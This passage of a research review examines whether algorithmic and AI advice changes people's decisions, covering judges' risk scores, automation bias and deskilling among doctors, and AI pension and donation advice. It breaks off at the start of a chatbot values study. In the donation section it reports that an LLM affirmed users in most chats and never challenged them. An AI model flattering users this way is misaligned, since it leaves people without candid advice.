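The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years. It was smaller when Stevenson and Doleac moved their two-year window forward by a year, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-scoring defendants whom judges diverted also fell gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) likewise describes Virginia's judges as relying less on the tool after an initial response.

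Perhaps the effects of novelty and training wore off, or judges tried the score and didn't find it useful. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics."

The decline looks more like a return to old habits than a lasting change in how judges assessed risk. The jump would also disappear if judges had learned the score's logic and no longer needed the box, because they would then treat people on either side of the line alike. But judges who had learned to recognise low-risk defendants should have kept diverting them, and they diverted fewer.

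### Sex offenders and the fear of blame

In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders that could only make recommended sentences harsher. The score had three cut-offs, which raised the top of a defendant's guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Defendants just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it.

*The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports that after Virginia adopted the risk scores, the overall chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Sentences for sexual assault rose, but the reform had also raised the bottom of the guideline range for that offense, which made leniency harder to justify. For rape, judges must have become more lenient towards low-scoring defendants,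 although the guidelines did not call for this.

The score only ranks offenders, so judges could not have learned from it that these offenders were, as a group, less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac prefer an explanation that several judges gave them in interviews. A judge who releases someone who then commits another crime can face public fury, while nobody notices a judge who imprisons someone who would have stayed out of trouble. With a low score on file, the judge can point to a second opinion. The paper calls this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose case featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. Virginia's judges have reason to care about public anger, since the state legislature votes on reappointing them every eight years.

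Blame makes a wrong release worse for the judge, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's version of the threshold formula, but here a low score reduces the blame. Suppose a judge counts a needless imprisonment as 1 unit of harm, and a release that ends in a new crime as 4 units, 2 for the harm to the public and 2 for the damage that blame does to the judge's career. The judge then imprisons anyone whose risk of a new crime is above 20%. If a low score halves the damage from blame, the threshold rises to 25%, and the judge releases someone with a 22% risk because of a change in incentives, not values.

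Stevenson and Doleac did not test this explanation directly. It rests on interviews and on the weakness of the alternative explanation. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial release, gives it some indirect support by linking judges' use of scores to their concerns about legitimacy, but the better evidence is from Kentucky.

### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

In 2011, Kentucky added advice against money bail to the risk levels that judges already had. In a 2024 draft of the Kentucky study, Albright estimates that this advice raised lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Judges who dealt with more Black defendants responded less, and Albright suggests they may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from political criticism.

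The effect of the Kentucky reform also faded. Megan Stevenson's earlier study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used more than a million criminal cases and found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and that more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.

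This counts against the simplest form of the blame explanation, because judges could still have pointed to the recommendation to deflect blame. Albright's data end in 2013, so they don't settle why judges drifted back. The recommendation may protect judges less once the reform is no longer new, or judges may have reacted to the missed court dates. Either way, five years of risk assessments did not give Kentucky's judges a lasting preference for leniency.

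Pennsylvania developed a sentencing score to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison, but many judges never started using it. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges called the score "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing", and some did not know that their courts were supposed to have it. Pruss attributes the lack of use mainly to organisational factors. Counties had different customs about presentence reports, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of resistance, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges.

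We can't learn much about the effect of using a tool from judges who ignore it. The same problem affects Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's broader finding that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which giving a judge a pretrial score made little overall difference. Small average effects could mean that judges' priorities are robust, or just that judges didn't use the scores.

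### The missing risk estimates

After Virginia's reform, sentences rose about 30% more steeply with a defendant's predicted risk, which Stevenson and Doleac reconstructed from court records. This result resembles Green and Chen's steeper bail curve. Judges may have become better at telling who was risky or given the same risk more weight. They may also have followed the box because the state had put it there. Sentences alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody recorded how likely the judges thought each defendant was to reoffend.

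It is also puzzling that courts seem to have stayed somewhat harsher on young defendants even as the jump at the cut-off shrank. The relative increase in young defendants' incarceration is 4.1 points when Stevenson and Doleac compare one year on each side of the reform, and 4.9 points when they compare four. If this disadvantage had disappeared over time, the estimate should be smaller when the comparison includes later years.

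That is the closest these data come to showing a lasting change in weights, but it has other possible explanations. Judges may have learned from the score that young people reoffend often, which would be a capability gain. Officials also got easier access to juvenile records at about the same time. The easier access applied to all cases, but it could have mattered more in the kinds of cases that received a score.

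It is unclear whose judgement changed. Almost 90% of felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas. Prosecutors could see the score while negotiating, and they often agreed the sentence before the judge saw the case. A judge can reject such a deal, so its terms partly reflect what the lawyers expect the judge to accept. To find out whether years with a score had changed how a judge weighs the factors in a case, researchers would need that judge's risk estimates from before and after, and some later decisions made without the score.

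## Automation bias and lost skill among doctors using AI

A biopsy or a panel of experts can often settle whether a doctor was right, whereas court records can't show whether a judge was right to jail a particular defendant. Researchers can therefore count doctors' mistakes and tell missed disease from false alarms. Doctors make more mistakes when an AI tool misleads them, and one study suggests that they also do worse when the tool is off. If so, they may have become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, or they may mind some mistakes less than they used to.

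### How automation bias works

Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms with software that draws boxes around suspicious areas. On one scan, the software boxes a harmless shadow that she had taken for normal tissue, so she changes her mind and sends the patient for a biopsy. On the next scan, the software doesn't mark a small tumour, and she misses it. Both are cases of automation bias. Researchers call following a wrong recommendation an error of commission, and missing something the system doesn't flag an error of omission.

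Attention, trust and workload all contribute to automation bias. When software marks areas of a scan with boxes, a doctor looks less closely at the rest of the scan. After a hundred accurate boxes she trusts the next one more, which is reasonable unless the software handles this kind of scan badly. Checking also takes time, so she will check fewer boxes when she has forty scans left in the afternoon. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists more often accept output that is wrong.

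The radiologist's values need not have changed. She missed the tumour because she thought a scan the software hadn't marked was probably clear. She may also have decided to check less, which looks more like a change of priorities but can still serve her old goals if the software is usually right and she spends the time saved on harder cases.

Research on automation bias began in aviation and reached medicine well before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* (2023) describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) recounts a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced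 radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

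Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given advice that included planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the faulty advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

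The comparison group had good AI advice, though, and no group worked without AI. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice, and the trial can't show how these doctors would have done alone. But in a simulation with 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping* also describes, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

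A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), suggests that misplaced trust was a large part of the problem. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. The intervention gave them better information about when to doubt the advice, but was not designed to make them care more about their patients.

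### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a doctor can tell sick patients from healthy ones and how readily the doctor says "sick". It treats each scan as giving the doctor some amount of evidence for disease. Scans of sick patients tend to give more evidence than scans of healthy ones, but the two groups overlap. The doctor picks a cut-off and says "sick" whenever the evidence is above it.

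Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the number of standard deviations between the average evidence from sick patients and the average from healthy ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A doctor with a negative *c* says "sick" readily, and one with a positive *c* is reluctant to.

Both can be calculated from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of sick patients whom the doctor calls sick, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of healthy patients whom the doctor calls sick. If the evidence in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, then:

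*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(69%) is about 0.5 and *z*(84%) is about 1, while *z*(31%) and *z*(16%) are about −0.5 and −1. Here are three invented results for the same doctor:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 | −½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 |
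| With AI, sensitivity improved | 84% | 16% | 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 | −½ (1.0 − 1.0) = 0 |
| With AI, criterion moved | 84% | 50% | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | −½ (1.0 + 0) = −0.5 |

With AI, the doctor finds 84% of the sick patients in both the second and third rows, so that figure alone can't show whether the doctor's ability improved. It did improve in the second row, where false alarms also fell. In the third row, the doctor is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones and has just started calling more patients sick.

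A moved criterion looks like a changed risk weight, and it may be one, but the best place for the cut-off also depends on how common the doctor thinks the disease is. If *p* is the share of patients the doctor expects to be sick, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is:

*c* = (1 / *d*′) × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed case)]

This is the threshold model with the doctor's prior expectation written out separately. A doctor who expects half the patients to be sick and considers both mistakes equally bad should have a *c* of 0. With a *d*′ of 1, *c* can shift to −0.5 in two simple ways. The doctor's weights can change, so that a missed case seems about 1.65 times as bad as a false alarm. Or the doctor's beliefs can change while the weights stay equal. For example, the software might flag so many scans that the doctor comes to believe, possibly correctly, that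 62% of patients are sick.

Better sensitivity can move the criterion too. For a doctor who expects half the patients to be sick and considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, the best *c* is −1.39 when *d*′ is 1 and −0.69 when *d*′ is 2, because a doctor with clearer evidence has less need to favor a positive diagnosis. To infer from a changed criterion that a doctor now weighs the two errors differently, a researcher needs to know both rates and the share of patients the doctor expected to be sick.

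### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over part of the work. The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors who use AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, an endoscopist examines the colon with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

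Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

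Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' sex, symptoms and whether they were over 60 made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. Less focus would be a loss of capability, while less motivation or responsibility would come closer to a change in priorities. They present this explanation as an assumption and did not measure any of the three. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on, which fits the focus explanation.

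Critics doubt that the AI caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may only have changed their habits.

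The results on AI days give the critics some support. With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction, though not significantly so. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, they should have detected more with it than they did before it was introduced. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI.

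The drop also varied between doctors and between centres. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Replying to letters about the study, they called it "hypothesis-generating".

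In one of those letters, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors had reallocated their skill. An endoscopist who can rely on the software to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the colon or deciding which growths matter. That is sensible while the software is running but becomes a problem if the habit persists when the software is off.

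Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced ones, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between this group's before and after rates was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors had many months to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

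Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the Polish ones because they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the drop is real but temporary. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre with AI in only half of its examination rooms, so these doctors also worked with and without it during the same period. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had been good at it to begin with. But the study covered a single centre, and the team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) cautions.

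Even if AI did cause the Polish drop, the detection rate is like a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, so it can't show whether the doctors saw fewer growths or had become more reluctant to remove the ones they saw. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the missing growths may have been mostly small ones. Small growths are harder to spot, so the doctors may have missed them by paying less attention. They may also have seen them and decided that they weren't worth the trouble, which would be a change in how much weight they gave to removing them. The number of harmless polyps the doctors removed would help to separate these explanations, since more reluctant doctors should have removed fewer of those too.

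### Repeating an AI's errors after it is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In three experiments, participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis, with or without recommendations from an AI that made systematic errors. The recommendations influenced participants' decisions, and those who had used the AI made the same errors when they later classified images without it.

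*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that the task was easy enough for people to do well unaided and that the AI's errors were noticeable. So participants copied the AI even though they could have reached an answer without it. The later paper also found that warning people about AI errors reduced how much they acquired the AI's bias.

This is carry-over, but the simplest explanation is that participants had learned a wrong rule about which images indicated disease. Nothing suggests that they had come to care less about misdiagnosis. A change in beliefs can look like a change in values in the data. If an AI wrongly calls every borderline image "sick" and people learn to do the same, their criterion will seem to have moved, although they have only learned the wrong label for those images.

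People can pick up good rules in the same way. *Warning people* also describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. If those criteria were sound, the clinicians became more capable.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

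Doctors who are unsure whether a patient is sick can often say so and order another test. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Their 3,132 participants were adults recruited online, not doctors, and the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it would not be a sensible way to find the answer.

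Across five experiments, participants answered six questions each and could always decline. In some conditions they won ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. The table shows how often participants declined:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
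|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, participants with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some participants with AI must have missed questions whose answers they knew or could have worked out.

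Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people feel they need to know less before answering when they can see a fluent reply. People may answer more often because they tolerate more error, or because they feel surer while their tolerance stays the same. The second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, favours greater confidence as the explanation. Without money at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. The average without AI includes people who declined to answer and presumably felt unsure, but that can't explain the gap. Even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the average for the rest would have been only about 36.

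Participants stood to win or lose ten cents, so answering was worthwhile if the chance of being right was above 50%. Average confidence with money at stake was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it, so someone following the 50% rule would typically have declined without AI and answered with it. Participants with AI greatly overestimated their chances, as they got only 17% right. In the terms used for the nurse, their risk estimate was wrong, but their risk weight need not have changed.

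Confidence probably doesn't fully explain why people with AI answered more often. Participants without AI answered 79% of the questions despite an average confidence well below 50, so they weren't following the payment rule closely. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as declining. Some people without AI may have been unwilling to make up an answer, whereas those with AI had one ready to copy. A greater tolerance for error would show up if people with AI answered more often at the same level of confidence, but Marcoccia and colleagues analysed confidence and declining separately. They leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt they had less to lose by committing to an answer, or were lulled by its fluency. Only the second would be a change in how much weight people gave to being wrong.

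The effect of money also suggests that people with AI still minded being wrong. In the third experiment, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, the stakes raised the share who declined by 6 points with AI and 9 points without it, a difference that was not significant. When AI was available, participants with money at stake also asked it for advice less often and got more answers right.

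## AI advice on pension portfolios and charitable donations

How much of a pension to put into shares, or how much of a lottery prize to give away, depends on what the person wants, so these questions have no single right answer, unlike whether a scan shows a tumour. AI advice on money could therefore change people's priorities without causing any mistake that a researcher could count. In two experiments from 2026, AI advice clearly changed how much risk people took with a pension but had no detectable effect on how much they gave to charity.

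### One pension, two recommendations

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk of their own workplace pensions. Participants divided a pension balance among eleven products, using a table of each product's past returns, risk grade and volatility (the standard deviation of its returns). They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own.

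The survey platform randomly gave half the participants an aggressive recommendation, with 60% of the money in high-risk products, and the other half a conservative one, with 20%. GPT-4 Turbo had produced the aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o the conservative one, from the same product table. Both recommendations were fixed in advance, so they did not depend on what the participant wanted. Half of each group also saw a short rationale.

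The pension balance was hypothetical, but a computer simulated each portfolio's returns until the participant reached 60, and the result determined a real bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won (about $22).

To measure how far people followed the advice, Choi and colleagues placed each portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

position = (*A* − *C*) · (*P* − *C*) / |*A* − *C*|²

*A*, *C* and *P* are the lists of eleven percentages in the aggressive recommendation, the conservative recommendation and the participant's portfolio. The dot means multiplying the two lists' entries for each product and adding up the results. The conservative recommendation has position 0, the aggressive one 1, and a portfolio halfway between them 0.5.

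People who got the aggressive recommendation ended up with final portfolios 0.37 further along this line than people who got the conservative one (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), or about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations.

| Aggressive compared with conservative | Difference between recommendations | Difference between final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | +3.1 points | +1.2 points |
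| Volatility | +6.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Share in high-risk products | +40 points | +13.7 points |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Volatility averaged about 7.5% before the advice, so a difference of 2.1 points is substantial. The Sharpe ratio measures risk-adjusted performance by dividing a portfolio's expected return above that of a safe product by its volatility. It averaged about 0.48 at the start, and the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from roughly −0.01 to +0.04. The two groups therefore took different amounts of risk for about the same reward per unit of risk. The calculation unrealistically assumes that the products' returns are uncorrelated. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the two recommendations swap places when ranked by Sharpe ratio.

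Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios. Nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation they had seen, on average making about half of the suggested adjustment. Choi and colleagues note that people typically treat advice from other people similarly, moving towards it but giving too much weight to their own first judgement.

The experiment had no group that revised its portfolio without advice, so it can compare two kinds of AI advice but not AI advice with no advice. Still, the results give no sign that AI makes savers take more risk in general. Among savers who revised their portfolios and saw no rationale, volatility rose by about 0.6 points after the aggressive recommendation and fell by 1.5 points after the conservative one.

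### Why taking more risk does not show a new risk attitude

How much risk people take depends on their beliefs and options as well as their risk attitude. A standard approximation in finance gives the best share of savings to put into a risky fund:

share = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance)

The extra return is what the saver expects the fund to earn above a safe account. Variance is volatility squared, and risk aversion is a number that is higher for more cautious people. A saver with a risk aversion of 2 who expects an extra return of 4% and a volatility of 20% should put 0.04 / (2 × 0.20²), or 50%, of her savings into the fund.

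If she comes to expect an extra return of 6% because of an AI recommendation, the best share rises to 75%, although she is as cautious as before. It would also rise to 75% if she still expected 4% but her risk aversion fell to about 1.3. She might also choose a share halfway between her own choice and the AI's without changing her beliefs or her attitude to risk.

Many participants in the pension experiment had mistaken beliefs about risk and return. When asked afterwards, 27% thought their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong about this changed their portfolios about as much as other participants, but less of the change was toward the AI's portfolio. Some may have formed the belief after the fact to justify ignoring the advice.

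If the AI had persuaded people to accept more risk, a written rationale should have strengthened its effect. Participants passed on 41% of the difference between the recommendations with a rationale and 32% without one, a gap that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, a larger trial that randomised 4,645 savings contracts held by real clients of a French investment platform, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) found that explaining a recommended level of risk did not make clients more likely to accept it. Neither study used a back-and-forth conversation, which might be more persuasive than a paragraph or a bar chart.

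The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues also provides a rough, unintended test of whether the advice changed risk attitudes. After the task, participants rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The researchers treat these ratings as a background characteristic, but the advice could have influenced them because participants had already seen it. The averages in the four groups were nearly identical, between 5.05 and 5.19. With 200 people per recommendation, such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about *d* = 0.28, so a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed.

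A proper test would have participants choose between lotteries before the advice and again several weeks later, with no AI to consult. Participants would know each lottery's odds and prizes, so new beliefs about pension products should not affect their choices. Lottery choices are a noisy measure, so participants should also answer a risk questionnaire both times. The test would also need a group that gets no advice, since risk attitudes can shift for other reasons. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of financial advice from LLMs, cites evidence that they shifted after the 2008 financial crisis.

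### Robo-advisers over weeks and years

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured people's risk attitude both before and after they used an AI adviser. The longest studies concern robo-advisers, automated services that ask clients about their finances and risk tolerance and then recommend or manage a portfolio. These studies track what people do with their money, but not how their attitude to risk changes.

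In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) had 742 people in the UK invest £50 of experimental wealth over ten weeks, and paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios. Before investing, everyone chose one of five lotteries, ranging from a certain 95p to a coin toss between 5p and about £2.08. The robo-adviser used this choice to calculate the best portfolio for each person. One group invested alone, another received recommendations, and for a third the robo-adviser carried out its recommendations unless the participant overruled it.

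By week ten, 39% of those investing alone had everything in a cash-like asset, compared with 25% of those who received recommendations and 0.4% of those whose recommendations took effect automatically. The two robo-adviser groups had access to the same kind of advice, but people in the first had to act on it themselves. Lambrecht and colleagues attribute the gap between these two groups to defaults and inertia, so it does not necessarily mean that the robo-adviser made people more willing to take risks.

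Their calculations also show how much risk-taking can change while risk attitude stays fixed. For someone in the middle of their five risk categories, the best share to hold in risky assets was 8% in the first three weeks and 24% in week four, when a new asset made it possible to offset some of the risk. A robo-adviser that helps people notice such an opportunity gives them a capability gain. After week ten, the researchers asked participants about their education, income and financial experience, but did not repeat the lottery choice.

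Field data cover longer periods. Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, studied clients of a German bank from two years before they joined its robo-adviser until up to three and a half years after. The share of their portfolios in risky assets rose by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 44.6%. Clients chose whether to join, so some may have joined because they already wanted more risk. But the increase was at least as large among clients who joined after the bank sent them an advertisement at a randomly chosen time. Loos and colleagues call this only limited evidence that the robo-adviser caused the change.

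The share of risky assets also rose in the money that these clients still managed outside the robo-adviser, though by much less. This is the nearest thing in these studies to carry-over. A new risk attitude could explain it, but so could a lesson about the benefits of index funds, which clients also bought more of, or the good stock-market returns of those years. The draft includes a plan to compare these clients with similar people who never joined, but reports no such comparison. A general lesson about spreading risk doesn't fit all the results, because the share of German investments in these other accounts went up.

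In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that employees in French savings plans paid more attention to their investments and traded more after taking up robo-advice, which they were free to ignore.

Robo-advisers could in principle supply the missing measurements, since some test their clients' risk tolerance repeatedly. One Chinese company asks clients to retake its 11-question survey about every two years. But Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, found that the company could raise clients' scores just by listing the answers in reverse order. In their randomised trial with 7,141 clients, 57% of those given the reversed survey scored in the most risk-tolerant category, compared with 48% of those given the original. Clients given the reversed survey were slightly less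 likely to buy a robo-advised product, but those who did put 3,280 yuan more into the aggressive strategy on average than buyers given the original.

A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that a client's attitude to risk has changed, even when their real investments change with it. The company's rules also distort the scores, because a client who wants a product above their risk category has to retake the survey and score higher. Yan and colleagues go further and argue that risk aversion has no fully determinate value, because both survey answers and investments vary with such details.

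### Donations after talking to an AI or a person

In the donation experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The money was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, discussed it with another participant, or had no discussion.

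The final sample was 572 people, of whom 423 made a donation decision and the rest acted as human advisers.

| Adviser | People deciding | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 144 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another person | 150 | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | 129 | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was significant, although participants rated the LLM much more highly than the human advisers. On seven-point scales, they gave the LLM 5.8 for rationality and 5.0 for how convincing its advice was, compared with 4.5 and 3.5 for human advisers (*d* = 0.98 and 0.91). Participants also said that the LLM had changed their minds somewhat more. Only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they were talking to one, but the donation results were the same for this group alone.

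With groups of this size and a standard deviation in donations of about £24, Maier and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about £8, or a third of a standard deviation, between the LLM group and the group without advice. They don't report this threshold, but it can be calculated from their figures. The LLM group gave £4.60 less, with a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. It is therefore still possible that talking to the LLM reduced donations by a third, which would matter a great deal to a charity.

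The comparison between the two kinds of adviser is more precise because participants in both groups stated a provisional amount before the chat. Adjusting for this amount reduces the smallest detectable difference to between £4 and £5. Committing to a figure beforehand may also have made people less open to advice. People in the group without advice stated no provisional amount, so the chat was not the only difference between them and the other groups.

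The LLM and the human advisers gave similar advice, which probably explains much of the null result. When advisers suggested an amount, the LLM's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90. Even if donors' choices had reflected 37% of that difference, as the pension savers' choices did, average donations would have differed by only about 30p. So the experiment doesn't show that people resist an LLM's advice more when it is about donations than when it is about investments.

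The similarity in the suggestions is surprising, because ChatGPT gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 trials when the researchers gave it the decision directly. In conversation, it adapted to the user, affirming what they were doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenging it. The pension recommendations, by contrast, stayed the same whatever the participant had chosen. An LLM that mostly agrees with its users may not change their decisions, though it could make them more comfortable with a selfish choice.

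In this experiment, the LLM shared facts about the charity more often than human advisers did, which might have encouraged some people to give more, while its reassurance might have led others to give less. These effects could have offset each other, leaving the average donation unchanged. If the facts alone had raised donations, that would have been a capability gain. The researchers could have checked for this by asking participants before and after the chat what they believed a donation would achieve.

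## A ten-minute chatbot conversation and a values questionnaire

Rahman and colleagues asked people about their values directly, rather than inferring them from bail decisions or pension portfolios. Participants filled in a questionnaire before and after talking through a dilemma with a chatbot that was instructed not to recommend anything. Right after the conversation, they put more weight on personal success and status than a comparison group did, but the difference had almost disappeared one task later.

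### Three rounds of advice

Rahman and colleagues recruited 200 US adults online and took each of them through three rounds. In every round, participants read a real request for advice, wrote at least 30 words in reply and filled in a values questionnaire. The researchers chose the requests from 3,000 Reddit posts that Huang, Qin and colleagues had collected for *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026). Each one set the writer's own interests against ties to other people:

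- Someone has the offer of a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now.
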